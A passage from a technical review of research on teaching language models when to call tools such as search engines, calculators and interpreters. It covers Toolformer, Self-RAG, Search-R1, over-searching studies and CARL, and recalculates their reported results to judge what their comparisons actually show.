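Schick and colleagues ran two controls to separate the effect of calling tools from the effect of further training. The first was GPT-J trained further on the same web pages without any calls. The second was Toolformer with the probability of opening a call set to zero. The table shows accuracy in per cent on T-REx (short statements with a missing fact), ASDiv (arithmetic word problems) and WebQuestions (factual questions).

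| | T-REx | ASDiv | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 31.9 | 7.5 | 18.5 |
| GPT-J, more training on plain text | 33.2 | 9.6 | 18.4 |
| Toolformer, calls disabled | 34.9 | 14.8 | 18.9 |
| Toolformer | 53.5 | 40.4 | 26.3 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 39.8 | 14.0 | 29.0 |

On ASDiv, Toolformer scored 32.9 points higher than GPT-J, and 7.3 points of that gain remained when tool calls were disabled. Training on plain text accounts for about 2 of those 7.3 points, and Schick and colleagues suspect that the rest came from training on so many worked calculations. On T-REx, disabling the tool removed 18.6 points of a 21.6-point gain, whereas most of the improvement from crop-and-zoom remained without the tool. The large loss on T-REx makes sense because a question-answering system can supply facts that GPT-J never stored.

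It also means that the T-REx score depends a lot on the tool Toolformer called. The question-answering tool was itself a language model with its own retrieval system, fine-tuned to answer factual questions, so Toolformer only had to pass the question on. For WebQuestions, Schick and colleagues withheld that tool because it would have made the task trivial. Toolformer had to search Wikipedia instead, often got back text that did not fit the query, and gained 7.4 points.

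The control can also reveal losses. On questions in German about an English paragraph, GPT-J scored 16.5%, Toolformer without calls 11.9%, and Toolformer with its translator 13.5%. The extra training on web pages lowered the score by 4.6 points, and the translator recovered only 1.6 of them. When Schick and colleagues repeated the method on four smaller models, those below about 775 million parameters scored much the same with tools as without, except with Wikipedia search.

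### The ten-likeliest rule

Under greedy decoding, a model always writes its most probable next token, so it starts a call only when that token is the call marker. Toolformer's headline results used a looser rule that started a call whenever the marker was among the ten most probable next tokens. Schick and colleagues did this to make the model more likely to use its tools, and they allowed only one call per question to keep it from getting stuck in a loop. They also reported results on T-REx under stricter rules.

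| When a call starts | Questions with a call | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, called | Accuracy, not called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (disabled) | 0% | 34.9% | – | 34.9% |
| Marker is the likeliest token | 40.3% | 47.8% | 53.0% | 44.3% |
| Marker is in the top three | 82.8% | 52.9% | 58.0% | 29.0% |
| Marker is in the top ten | 98.1% | 53.5% | 54.0% | 22.5% |

The headline figure of 53.5% therefore comes from a model that called a tool on nearly every question. Under greedy decoding, where the model had a real choice, it called a tool on 40.3% of questions. Judging how well it chose requires its score on those questions without the tool. The paper does not report that score, but simple arithmetic gives it if we assume that the remaining questions would score the same with the tool disabled. This assumption is quite safe because greedy decoding is deterministic, and blocking a token that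 the model was not going to write should leave its answer unchanged.

The uncalled questions then contribute 0.597 × 44.3, or 26.4 points, to the disabled model's 34.9. The other 8.5 points must come from the called questions, so the disabled model's accuracy on those is 8.5 / 0.403, or about 21%. With calls enabled, the model got 53% of them right, so the calls it made on its own raised accuracy on these questions by about 32 percentage points.

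The looser rule added calls on a further 57.8% of questions and raised overall accuracy by 5.7 points, so accuracy on those additional questions rose by about 10 points on average. This estimate assumes that scores on the questions already called stayed the same, but they may have changed, because a lower threshold can start a call earlier in the sentence and with a different query. Under the stricter rule, Toolformer had picked out the questions where a tool helped most. Calling on a random 40.3% of questions would have raised accuracy by between 7 and 8 points, while Toolformer's selection raised it by 12.9, about 5 points more. Calling on almost every question raised it by 18.6 points, because the calls added by the looser rule also helped on average.

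Schick and colleagues say that Toolformer is somewhat calibrated under greedy decoding but not under the looser rules, where the questions it answers without a call score below average. They are right if calibration means calling the tool on questions the model would get wrong without it. The model could already answer about half of the questions added by the top-three rule, so inability to answer hardly explains those calls. But the benefit per question still fell with each looser rule, from 32 points for the greedy calls to about 12 for those added by the top-three rule and 4 or less for the last group, even though the model did poorly on that group without help. One would hope for this pattern from a filter that selects for benefit, although it comes from a single dataset and the last figure is sensitive to rounding.

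Toolformer's own decisions about when to call a tool worked much less well on WebQuestions. Under greedy decoding it made calls on 8.5% of questions and scored 19.3%, only 0.4 points above its 18.9% with calls disabled. When it made calls on every question, it scored 26.3%, a gain of over 7 points. The paper's separate scores for questions with and without calls under greedy decoding average to 19.7%, not the reported 19.3%, so a finer breakdown of that result would not be useful.

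The two datasets together suggest that Toolformer learned fairly well where a call is more useful, but learned poorly how useful a call must be to be worth making. The researchers set that cut-off themselves through the decoding rule. Toolformer probably learned the cut-off poorly because its training documents contain many tokens and very few calls. A model trained to predict such text will give the marker a low probability almost everywhere, including where a call would help.

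### What the method could not teach

Schick and colleagues generated the calls for each tool separately, so no training example used one tool's result as the input to another. Chaining tools this way would help with questions such as which team Cristiano Ronaldo plays for, where the model should get today's date and then ask about that date. Toolformer consulted the calendar on 0.2% of these questions, and its limit of one call would have prevented the second step anyway. The limit also prevented it from rewording a failed search or browsing through several results.

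Schick and colleagues also found that the exact wording of an input often determined whether Toolformer called a tool at all. The method didn't account for the resources each call used. The threshold τ could have done this, since a higher threshold for a resource-intensive tool would keep only the calls that helped enough to justify their use. Instead, they set τ for each tool to get enough examples.

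### Labels from a stronger model

Most of Toolformer's successors trained on questions or instructions instead of web text, so they needed another source for the label of whether to call a tool. Some took it from a stronger model. In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) showed OpenAI's GPT-4 an instruction and its answer and asked whether documents from the web would improve the response. They collected several thousand judgements and trained a smaller model, the critic, to imitate them. The critic added marks to a large training set sentence by sentence, and a final model learned to write the marks itself, including one that requests retrieval.

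Self-RAG learns when to retrieve from GPT-4's judgments of the text. The model being trained never attempts the question, so the labels don't reflect gaps in its own knowledge. Such labels must miss differences between models. Cheng and colleagues later found that two small models can differ in whether they need a calculator on more than a third of problems. Self-RAG retrieves when the probability of the "yes" mark passes a threshold, which an operator can lower for factual work or raise for a personal essay. Toolformer's decoding rule also adjusted how readily the model made calls, but Self-RAG's threshold is a more sensible control. Self-RAG outperformed ChatGPT and a Llama 2 model with retrieval on several kinds of task. However, it also learned to judge whether each passage was relevant and whether its own sentence had support, and then to pick the best of several drafts, so the comparison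 cannot isolate the effect of its decisions about when to retrieve.

Qian and colleagues also relied on a stronger model for SMART, taking its worked solutions largely from GPT-4o. They were responding to unnecessary tool use. They gave two GPT-based agent systems 50 school maths questions that needed no tools and told them to use tools only when necessary. Both used tools anyway and took about ten times as long as GPT alone, and one kept saving its results to files.

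Qian and colleagues based their labels on what the source datasets already recorded. Tim Cook's job changes slowly, so a model can recall it, whereas Apple's latest chip changes quickly, so a model needs to search for it. Using the same label for every model is reasonable for facts like these, because no model can remember what happened after its training ended, but it is more doubtful for arithmetic. They also removed questions whose steps were all of one kind, so every remaining example required both memory and tools. They report 24% less tool use and over 37% better performance, and on two outside tests the models kept their accuracy with a fifth of the calls. The drop in calls is good evidence that the models' decisions changed, but the rise in performance is harder to attribute to those decisions, because the same examples also taught the models how GPT-4o solves the problems.

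### Labels from the model's own successes and failures

The alternative is to let the model try using tools itself. In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025) described a calculator, a Wikipedia search engine and a translator to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and had it answer training questions. They then fine-tuned the model on its own correct attempts and compared three ways of selecting those attempts. The table shows the share of questions on which the model called a tool, followed by its accuracy, for TriviaQA (general knowledge), GSM8K (school maths) and PopQA, Mallen and colleagues' dataset of questions about mostly obscure subjects.

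| | TriviaQA | GSM8K | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools offered, no training | – / 77.9% | – / 66.9% | – / 31.6% |
| Tools offered, no training | 14.5% / 75.8% | 7.2% / 64.2% | 36.2% / 34.2% |
| Trained on correct attempts with a call | 67.0% / 65.9% | 75.2% / 48.6% | 84.8% / 35.0% |
| Trained on all correct attempts | 6.6% / 75.9% | 5.1% / 64.6% | 34.7% / 35.7% |
| Trained on correct attempts without a call | 1.5% / 77.6% | 0.5% / 64.6% | 9.6% / 33.6% |

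A model trained only on successful calls used a calculator on three-quarters of the maths problems and lost nearly 16 points. A correct answer after a call does not show that the call helped, since the model might have been right without it. Toolformer's filter would have removed many of those examples, because it checks what would have happened without the call's result. As with TALM, every training example included a call, so the model could not learn from them when to leave one out.

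Luo and colleagues also tried a method that does compare responses with and without tools. They collected questions that the model got right with tools available and wrong without them, and trained it to prefer the correct response. In the better of their two basic versions, this training hardly changed how often the model called tools. Accuracy rose by about a point on PopQA but fell slightly on the other datasets. Perhaps the pairs were too one-sided, because they left out every question on which the model did better from memory than with the tool.

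Training on all correct attempts gave the best balance. The resulting model called tools less than half as often as the untrained model on TriviaQA and about 30% less often on GSM8K. Its call rate hardly changed on PopQA, where it was 2.1 points more accurate than the model trained on attempts without calls. Luo and colleagues think it had probably learned when to use tools. But the accuracy gain may also come from searching more, since it called more than three times as often as that model on PopQA, where calls help on average. Testing whether it chose well within PopQA would require its accuracy on the same questions with and without a search.

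Labruna, Campos and Azkune (2024) ran that test in *When to Retrieve*, using a simple label. They asked a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model each training question without any help. If it answered correctly, the question became an example of answering directly. If it failed, the question became an example of writing a marker that requests retrieval, and a second example showed the right passage and the answer. The label records whether the model needed help on one attempt, but not whether a passage would have helped it answer correctly.

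One version of the resulting model, Adapt-LLM, was trained on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. On PopQA, it triggered retrieval for 84% of questions, and the retrieved passages raised its accuracy on them from 9.9% to 33.4%. On the remaining 16%, it scored 62.9% from memory, and adding a passage would have lowered that to 57.7%. The model could therefore identify, to a useful degree, which questions it could answer without retrieval.

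How much that knowledge helped again depends on the comparison. Adapt-LLM scored 38.2%, and a separate model trained to retrieve every time scored 36.6%. Based on the figures above, Adapt-LLM would itself have scored about 37.3% if it had retrieved every time, so only about half of its 1.6-point lead came from deciding when to retrieve. The rest came from some difference between the two trained models. Compared with retrieving at random for 84% of questions, Adapt-LLM's choices raised its score by nearly 4 points.

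Labruna and colleagues present their 84% as an improvement on Toolformer, which they say overuses its tools because it searched on 99.3% of factual questions. That figure comes from the rule that triggers a tool call whenever the call token is among the ten most likely next tokens. Under greedy decoding, the same model searched too rarely, on 8.5% of WebQuestions. Labruna and colleagues name the retriever, not the decision to search, as Adapt-LLM's main bottleneck. Its accuracy was much higher when they gave it the correct passage instead of the retrieved one.

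## What does a reward for the final answer teach a model that can search?

Adapt-LLM could request a passage, but it did not write the search query and could not try again if the passage was useless. A search agent writes its own queries and can search again. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained one by reinforcement learning, without worked examples of when to search or what to type. It rewarded only a correct final answer, so the model had to learn when and how to search from that signal alone. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, also used no supervised examples of the reasoning steps.

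### A rollout in Search-R1

Every question comes with the same instructions. The model must reason first, may call a search engine if it finds that it lacks some knowledge, may search as often as it likes, and can answer directly once it needs nothing more. Separate pairs of tags enclose the reasoning, the queries, the search results and the answer. A rollout then runs as follows:

1. The model writes some reasoning, then either a query or an answer.
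2. After a query, generation pauses while a program searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and inserts the three best-matching passages.
3. The model reasons about the passages, then searches again or answers.
4. If it writes neither a proper query nor a proper answer, the program inserts a sentence telling it to rethink.
5. The rollout ends when the model answers or has used up four actions.

The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The model may therefore get no reward for a correct answer in different words, and it gets none for a good search query by itself.

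One test question was where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. A model trained without search identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered Houston. The search agent first found that the fragrance was Britney Spears's, then that she was born in McComb, Mississippi. It already had the city and state, but it ran a third search for McComb's location before answering correctly. Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as self-verification.

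Rewarding a successful rollout normally makes every token in it more likely, including retrieved Wikipedia text that the model did not write. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved tokens, so the model reads them but they contribute nothing to the training loss. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 43.1% over seven sets of questions when trained with masking and 34.3% without it.

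### PPO and GRPO

Jin and colleagues tried two training algorithms. For a token with advantage A, both maximise

min[ρ × A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A]

where ρ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model sampled the rollout. The clip function holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2, so there is nothing more to gain from a good token once its probability has risen by a fifth. A small penalty also discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point.

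The algorithms differ in how they calculate A. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the default in Search-R1, trains a second network, called the critic, to predict the final reward from the text so far. With Jin and colleagues' settings, a token's advantage is essentially the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the need for a critic, as *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) explains, by comparing several rollouts of the same question. A rollout with reward r has the advantage

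A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

GRPO learned faster than PPO in Search-R1, but its training sometimes collapsed. The 7-billion-parameter base model, which had no instruction training, averaged 35.0% with GRPO and 43.1% with PPO. The other 3- and 7-billion-parameter models did slightly better with GRPO.

### Two groups of eight rollouts

The formula shows what this reward can teach a model about *when* to search. Suppose the model generates eight rollouts on a question it can answer from memory and eight on one it can't.

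| | Rollouts that search | Rollouts that answer from memory | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known question | 2, all correct | 6, all correct | 1 | 0 | 0 for every rollout |
| Unknown question | 3, all correct | 5, all wrong | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 with search, −0.77 without |

On the unknown question, training rightly makes searching more likely and answering from memory less likely. On the known question, every reward equals the mean, so every rollout gets an advantage of zero, including those that searched needlessly. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, drops such groups from training. PPO gives nearly the same result, because a good critic predicts a reward close to 1 on a question that the model always gets right.

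The reward does discourage searches that cause errors. Suppose that four of the eight rollouts on the known question search, and a bad page misleads one of them. The mean reward is 0.875, so the misled rollout has an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven have +0.38 each. The advantages sum to −1.51 for the four searching rollouts and +1.51 for the four direct answers, so searching becomes less likely. When Jin and colleagues supplied five passages per search instead of three, average accuracy was 40.0% rather than 43.1%. They suggest that irrelevant passages may have discouraged the model from using search results.

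Outcome reward can teach a model whether a search helps or hurts, but not whether a harmless search was necessary. Because the same weights produce the decision to search on every question, training on questions the model can't answer from memory can also change how often it searches on questions it can. For example, suppose a model searches on 25% of questions of each kind, and training on the unknown questions raises its search rate there to 98%, a shift of 5 in log-odds. If half of that shift carries over to the known questions, the search rate there rises to 80%. Only the small penalty for drifting from the starting model pushes it back down. The model could treat the two kinds differently if it had a reliable internal signal of what it knows, but the reward gives it little reason to use one.

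Because the checker scores only the final answer, GRPO would give the third search in the Curious example as much credit as the first two. These errors partly cancel out over many rollouts. If a redundant search appears equally often in successes and failures, its average advantage is zero, so training neither encourages nor removes it. PPO's critic can distinguish steps within a rollout, since its prediction should rise once a useful passage arrives, but it would not systematically penalise a harmless search either.

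### What each baseline leaves mixed together

Search-R1's main result is a 41% relative improvement for the 7-billion-parameter model over retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which always retrieves once, using the question as the query. The table separates scores on three sets of mostly single-fact questions from scores on four sets that require combining facts. The averages for each type come from the published scores.

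| | Single-fact questions | Multi-step questions | All seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search, no training | 22.7% | 14.6% | 18.1% |
| RAG, no training | 44.2% | 20.0% | 30.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 34.6% | 22.4% | 27.6% |
| Search-R1 | 52.5% | 36.1% | 43.1% |

The 25-point lead over direct answering combines the effects of search and training. Reinforcement learning without search closes over a third of that gap, probably in part because it teaches the model to phrase answers in the form the exact-match checker accepts. Phrasing certainly seems to matter. Before this training, the model's score fell to 10.6% when it reasoned step by step before answering, and reasoning is unlikely to have made it forget so many facts.

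Search-R1's lead over RAG doesn't isolate the value of choosing when to search. RAG resembles the "always call" policy, but the two systems also differ in training, in who writes the query, and in how many searches they can make. The lead is twice as large on multi-step questions (16 points) as on single-fact ones (8 points). This suggests that Search-R1 makes better use of search, because a single search with the original question often cannot find the second fact. Masking also accounts for much of the lead, since without it Search-R1 would have beaten RAG by only 4 points.

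The model trained without search is the most informative baseline because it had the same training data and a similar reward. It scored 15.5 points lower than Search-R1, which gives an estimate of what access to search adds to training. This comparison can't show whether Search-R1 chose well when to search, because the baseline is a different model that never had that choice. Measuring the choice would require running the trained Search-R1 with search blocked and again with search required. *s3* (2025) makes a related criticism, that training one model both to search and to answer makes it hard to isolate improvements in retrieval.

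The results for the 3-billion-parameter base model also suggest that it matters how a model uses search. On single-fact questions, the model scored 19 points higher when trained with search than without it. On multi-step questions, it scored about a point lower (17.4% against 18.7%), while the instruction-tuned version trained with search reached 25.3%. The base model's scores on all four multi-step sets were close to RAG's. It seems to have learned to search once but not to chain searches, although Jin and colleagues do not report its search counts.

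### What a rising number of calls measures

During the first 100 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter base model's responses became much shorter and its reward rose slightly. Jin and colleagues say it was dropping filler words and adapting to the task. After that, the reward rose faster, and so did the number of valid searches per rollout. Responses also grew longer, partly because their length includes the retrieved passages.

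When the number of valid searches rises, the model may be searching on more questions, searching more times per question, or writing correct tags where it used to write broken ones. Broken tags waste one of the four actions, so learning the format can raise accuracy even if the model's judgement and queries don't change. Instruction-tuned models started with higher rewards and improved faster, but the base models eventually reached similar training rewards. This would be expected if much of the early learning is learning to follow instructions. Search-R1 originally had no separate reward for format, but later versions did, according to *Search-R1-v0.3* (PeterJinGo, 2025), a collection of models on Hugging Face.

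Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tackle the format problem differently in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*. At the start of training, they include three worked examples of searching in the prompt for every rollout. After some training they reduce the number to two, and then to none, so the model has to produce the format without help. Exact-match accuracy makes up 80% of the reward and format the other 20%.

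In the final stage, the number of valid tool calls rose while the reward stayed fairly steady. Ye and colleagues interpret this as the model internalising tool use. But some of the rise may come from the model relearning a format that the examples had supplied, and without a rise in reward, it is weak evidence that the model made better decisions about when to call tools.

The format score also directly rewards searching. A rollout that never searches loses 0.1 of its format score, or 0.02 of the total reward. GRPO magnifies this small difference because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If all eight rollouts answer a question correctly but only two of them search, those two earn 1.00 and the others 0.98. The standard deviation is below 0.009, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if the two that searched had been right and the other six wrong.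 The reward therefore teaches the model to search even on questions it can answer from memory.

Ye and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model averaged 49.1% on five question sets, compared with 38.2% for Search-R1. A better search engine may explain some of the gain, because Ye and colleagues describe using live Google results for their own model, while the Search-R1 scores match those Jin and colleagues published using 2018 Wikipedia. Ye and colleagues' results also depended heavily on the training schedule. When they added a stage with one example before the stage with none, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 75.4% to 20.8%. The model trained this way finished over 80% of questions within two search turns, and they think it had learned to stop too early.

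### Over-searching in general-purpose models

Exact match gives "nobody knows" a zero, the same as a wrong guess, even when the question has no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested whether search makes models worse at recognising such questions. The researchers, from Apple and Duke University, assembled nearly 1,200 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones asked about future events, contained false assumptions ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or were too vague. Each had a similar answerable question, such as how many cubs a tiger has.

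Nine models answered questions with and without a Wikipedia search tool, making up to ten searches per question. With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. On unanswerable questions, the reported average rate at which models correctly declined to give a definite answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. However, the nine models' individual scores without search average 53.6%, so the fall is closer to 6 points. More than half of it comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost only about 2.5 points on average.

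To count unnecessary searches, Xie and colleagues took the questions that six models had answered correctly and cut their searches short to find the smallest number after which the model still answered correctly. The models had made 0.62 searches per question on average but needed only 0.36, an excess of about 70%, or roughly one unnecessary search for every four questions. The method probably overstates the excess, because a model that guesses correctly after fewer searches is counted as not having needed the rest. It also leaves out every question that the model got wrong, where the waste could be larger.

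Xie and colleagues argue that reasoning models over-search more. They base this partly on tokens per correct response, which counts the tokens a model writes, a quarter of the tokens it reads, and 500 for each search. Reasoning models write long chains of thought, so their totals are high even without a search tool. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, rose from 722 tokens per correct response without search to 1,020 with it, while GPT-4o-mini rose from 176 to 828. On the questions it handled correctly, o4-mini also made half as many searches as GPT-4o-mini and had a smaller percentage excess (64% against 75%). These figures are not evidence that training for reasoning made o4-mini search more freely.

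The study shows that widely used models search more than they need to, but it can't show that outcome reward caused this. Xie and colleagues tested finished models whose developers had trained them in many different ways, and did not compare the same model before and after training with outcome reward.

### Tool calls during outcome-only training

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tracked models through training, although the tool was a Python interpreter for maths rather than a search engine. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on worked examples, then trained them with DAPO and an outcome reward. As training went on, the 7-billion-parameter model went from an average of 2.2 calls to 6.8 on problems from AIME, a maths competition for strong school students.

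Zeng and colleagues compare this with a ceiling of reasonable use, which they estimated from the fine-tuned model's calls in successful attempts before reinforcement learning. The trained models exceeded that ceiling, but it may be too low for them, since a stronger model may solve harder problems that need more calculation. More persuasive evidence comes from continuing the training with a small penalty for each call. Calls fell by about two-thirds on their tests and average accuracy fell by only about a point, so most of the extra calls had been unnecessary.

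They also tested 16 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each model first attempted every problem eight times without tools. Zeng and colleagues labelled a problem simple for a model if the model solved it at least half the time and complex otherwise, then gave the model access to the interpreter. A model that decided well would call the interpreter much more on its complex problems than on its simple ones. The differences were tiny, as these averages show.

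| | Calls per simple problem | Calls per complex problem | Change in accuracy on simple problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial and large open models | 0.53 | 0.58 | −6.8 points |
| Models trained by reinforcement learning to use code | 1.42 | 1.57 | −3.3 points |
| Other open models | 0.86 | 0.93 | −14.5 points |

The last column probably exaggerates the harm, because the same eight attempts appear to determine both which problems count as simple and the score without tools. A problem on which the model got lucky is more likely to count as simple, and the model will tend to do worse on it in any second test, with or without an interpreter.

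A second experiment largely avoids this problem. Zeng and colleagues gave models 1,024 attempts at each problem without tools, so that luck would have little effect on the measured success rates, and grouped the problems by success rate. The number of tool calls did not consistently fall as the success rate rose. Qwen3-8B made about 2.2 calls per problem even on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without tools, and above a success rate of about 80%, the tool lowered its accuracy. On problems it solved less than 20% of the time, it often made no calls. Some of those missed calls may not have reduced accuracy, because Python cannot help a model that cannot find an approach to the problem.

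### Is overuse a failure to learn?

If a search costs nothing and rarely does harm, a model that searches too often is close to optimal for accuracy. Zeng and colleagues call this "rational overuse" and derive it from a simple rule. A model should call a tool when

p1 − p0 > (λ / R) × extra cost of the call

where p1 − p0 is the benefit of the call, R is the reward for a correct answer, and λ is how much the reward counts cost. Outcome-only training sets λ to zero. Any improvement then justifies a call, even an increase of 0.01 percentage points in the chance of success. In the earlier hundred-question example, searching every time scored 62, only 4 points below perfect choice. A high call rate is therefore what this objective asks for, and it says little about whether the model can tell what it knows.

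Xie and colleagues' results support this argument for answerable questions. When they raised the number of searches o4-mini could make from one to 19, its overall accuracy stayed between about 60% and 61%, but the number of tokens used per correct response rose from about 3,500 to 9,100. A reward for accuracy alone would hardly distinguish the version that used fewer tokens from the one that used more. More searching did do harm on unanswerable questions, but training only on answerable questions, as Search-R1 does, never penalises that.

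The argument fails where calls make answers worse, because outcome reward should then discourage them. This happens with ReTool-32B, which was trained by reinforcement learning to use code. On GSM8K, with simple and complex problems pooled to remove the bias from sorting them, the model scored about 95% without the interpreter and 89% with it available, when it made about three calls per problem. But on AIME problems, the interpreter raised its score from about 18% to 33%.

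Calling the tool on school problems thus lowered ReTool-32B's score by about 6 points, unless having the tool in the prompt did some of the damage. A likely explanation is that the model was trained on harder maths problems, where code often helps, and the habit of calling carried over to easy problems, where it does harm. The supervised examples used before reinforcement learning could also have taught it that habit. Separating the effects of the two training stages would require testing the model on the same school problems, with and without the interpreter, after each one.

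## Does training aimed at the decision raise accuracy or only save calls?

An outcome reward does not penalize searches that don't harm the answer, so a model trained on it alone has little reason to stop making them. Several groups have therefore trained models specifically on the decision of whether to search. Two of the resulting methods reduce searches and also raise accuracy, which looks like direct evidence that better decisions produce more correct answers. If so, the additional correct answers should come from questions where the model changed whether it searched, and the published figures are detailed enough to check this.

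### A critic at every boundary

The largest gain comes from CARL (Competence-Aware Reinforcement Learning), which Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, developed at Microsoft AI. In ordinary PPO, the critic predicts the final reward at every token. CARL's critic predicts it only at the points where a tool changes the context. These points divide a rollout into three kinds of segment:

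- Invoke: the model reasons and writes a block of Python code, which can do arithmetic or call a search function. A program runs the code and adds the raw output to the context.
- Assimilate: the model writes a short extract of whatever matters in that output. The program then deletes the raw output and keeps the extract.
- Commit: the model writes its final answer.

A rollout with one call has three segments, and each further call adds two. If the model answers from memory, the rollout is a single commit segment.

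Let V be the critic's estimate, at a given boundary, of the chance that the rollout will end in a correct answer. The advantage of an invoke or assimilate segment is

A = V(after the segment) − V(before the segment)

and the advantage of the commit segment is the reward, 1 or 0, minus the last V. Every token in a segment gets that segment's advantage.

Kumar and colleagues give the example of a question about when a film's director was born. The search returned a passage with the director's name and birth year, but the model extracted only the name. The paper reports advantages of +0.28 for the search and −0.22 for the extraction. The table below works through the rollout, assuming that the critic started at 0.30 and the final answer was wrong. The last column gives the advantages when each is computed from the final outcome instead of the critic's value at the next boundary.

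| Segment | V before | V after | CARL's advantage | Outcome minus V before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoke: finds the name and the year | 0.30 | 0.58 | +0.28 | −0.30 |
| Assimilate: drops the year | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.22 | −0.58 |
| Commit: gives a wrong answer | 0.36 | 0 (the reward) | −0.36 | −0.36 |

CARL's three advantages add up to −0.30, which is the reward minus the starting estimate, so CARL only changes how the credit is divided among the segments. The good search gets a positive advantage even though the rollout failed. In the last column its advantage is negative, as it would be under GRPO, which would give all three segments the same negative advantage.

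The method depends on the critic being right about each step, which it often is. An annotator examined 300 search-extract pairs. The critic's value estimate, V, rose 79% of the time when the extract kept the answer the search had found, and fell 72% of the time when the extract lost it.

### Why would this reduce needless searches?

Kumar and colleagues' explanation is that on an easy question the critic's value estimate, V, is already high, so a search can't raise it much, and training reinforces a direct answer more strongly. This explanation is incomplete, because CARL with a perfect critic does not, in expectation, discourage a harmless search either. If the model gets a question right nine times in ten, with or without a search, an accurate critic starts at 0.9 and stays there after the search, so the invoke segment earns about zero. A direct answer earns +0.1 when it is right and −0.9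 when it is wrong, which also averages zero.

The pressure probably comes from what the critic learned beforehand. Kumar and colleagues first trained it on 32,000 rollouts by the untrained model. They asked that model each question five times without tools and counted the question as answerable without them if at least one attempt was correct. Then they collected rollouts on both kinds of question, half with tools forbidden and half with a tool required. The required calls on answerable questions were meant to teach the critic that unnecessary tool calls add risk. A critic that has learned this will assign a lower value to the state after such a call, so the call gets a negative advantage even when the answer is correct.

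After this warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter model's critic gave a random answerable question a higher starting estimate than a random unanswerable one 93% of the time. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that the critic can identify the limits of the model's own knowledge. But V predicts success in rollouts that may include searches, which weakens this evidence. A low V can mean that the model can't answer from memory or that it will fail even after searching. The results show that the second kind of question is common here.

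### Where the 6.7 points fall

Kumar and colleagues compared CARL with the PPO version of Search-R1, which they trained on the same data with the same critic warm-up. On 500 questions from each of three multi-step question sets, the 7-billion-parameter CARL model averaged 42.2% exact match, against 35.5% for Search-R1. The gap was almost the same (6.6 points) on all 22,398 questions.

The paper also reports results for the questions that the untrained model could answer alone, about 370 of the 1,500. On these, CARL searched 38.6% of the time and got 87.0% right, while Search-R1 searched 82.6% of the time and got 77.2% right. On the rest, CARL searched 97.8% of the time and Search-R1 95.4%. The paper doesn't give accuracy for these, but it can be calculated by subtraction.

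| | Answerable alone | Not answerable alone | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 370 | 1,130 | 1,500 |
| CARL, correct | 322 (87%) | 311 (28%) | 633 |
| Search-R1 PPO, correct | 286 (77%) | 247 (22%) | 533 |
| Share of the 6.7-point gain | 2.4 points | 4.3 points | 6.7 points |

Nearly two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from questions on which both models almost always search. CARL searched on 2.4% more of them, or about 27 questions. If those extra searches succeeded at CARL's usual rate of 28%, they added about 7 correct answers, or half a point. The remaining gain of roughly 3.8 points must come from better queries, better extracts, better reasoning or better choices about whether to search again.

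CARL's biggest gain over Search-R1, 8.3 points, was on MuSiQue, where the untrained model could answer only 7% of questions without searching, so there was little to gain by skipping searches. Two annotators sorted 100 of CARL's remaining errors on MuSiQue. They attributed 48 to irrelevant search results and 49 to poor queries, extracts, reasoning or final answers, so at most 3 could have come from a failure to search. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the keyword search with a commercial search engine, without retraining, accuracy on MuSiQue rose from 30.4% to 45.0%.

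The other 2.4 points came from questions on which CARL searched much less, but it may also have searched better. In a robustness test, Kumar and colleagues made CARL search on 200 questions that it could answer alone, and it still got 85.5% right, compared with 87.0% when it was free to choose. Skipping searches therefore seems to add about 1.5 points on a quarter of the questions, or 0.4 points overall. This estimate is rough because the 200 questions came from two of the three datasets and one training run, and sampling error alone is about five points either way. The same choices would also help Search-R1 more if its searches spoil more answers than CARL's do. Still, decisions on these questions could have contributed at most 2.4 points, and probably contributed much less.

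The pattern is stronger in the smaller model. With 3 billion parameters, CARL scored 10.6 points higher than Search-R1 overall. The model could answer about 260 of the 1,500 questions on its own, and CARL's 11.2-point lead on those questions accounts for only 1.9 points of the overall gain.

The label "answerable alone" is generous because it can include questions that the model usually gets wrong. A question that the model gets right one time in five has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts, and searching on such a question is hardly overuse. Kumar and colleagues checked this on the 3-billion-parameter models by keeping only the questions that the untrained model had answered correctly all five times. CARL searched on 33.5% of these and Search-R1 on 84.1%, so the difference in behaviour is real. The accuracy gap stayed at about 11 points.

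Kumar and colleagues also report a result that is hard to reconcile with CARL's reward. They say CARL gave a wrong answer on only 9% of 200 questions it could not answer alone. If it gets about 28% of such questions right, it must have given no answer on about 63%, although its reward does not encourage this.

### Which part of CARL does the work?

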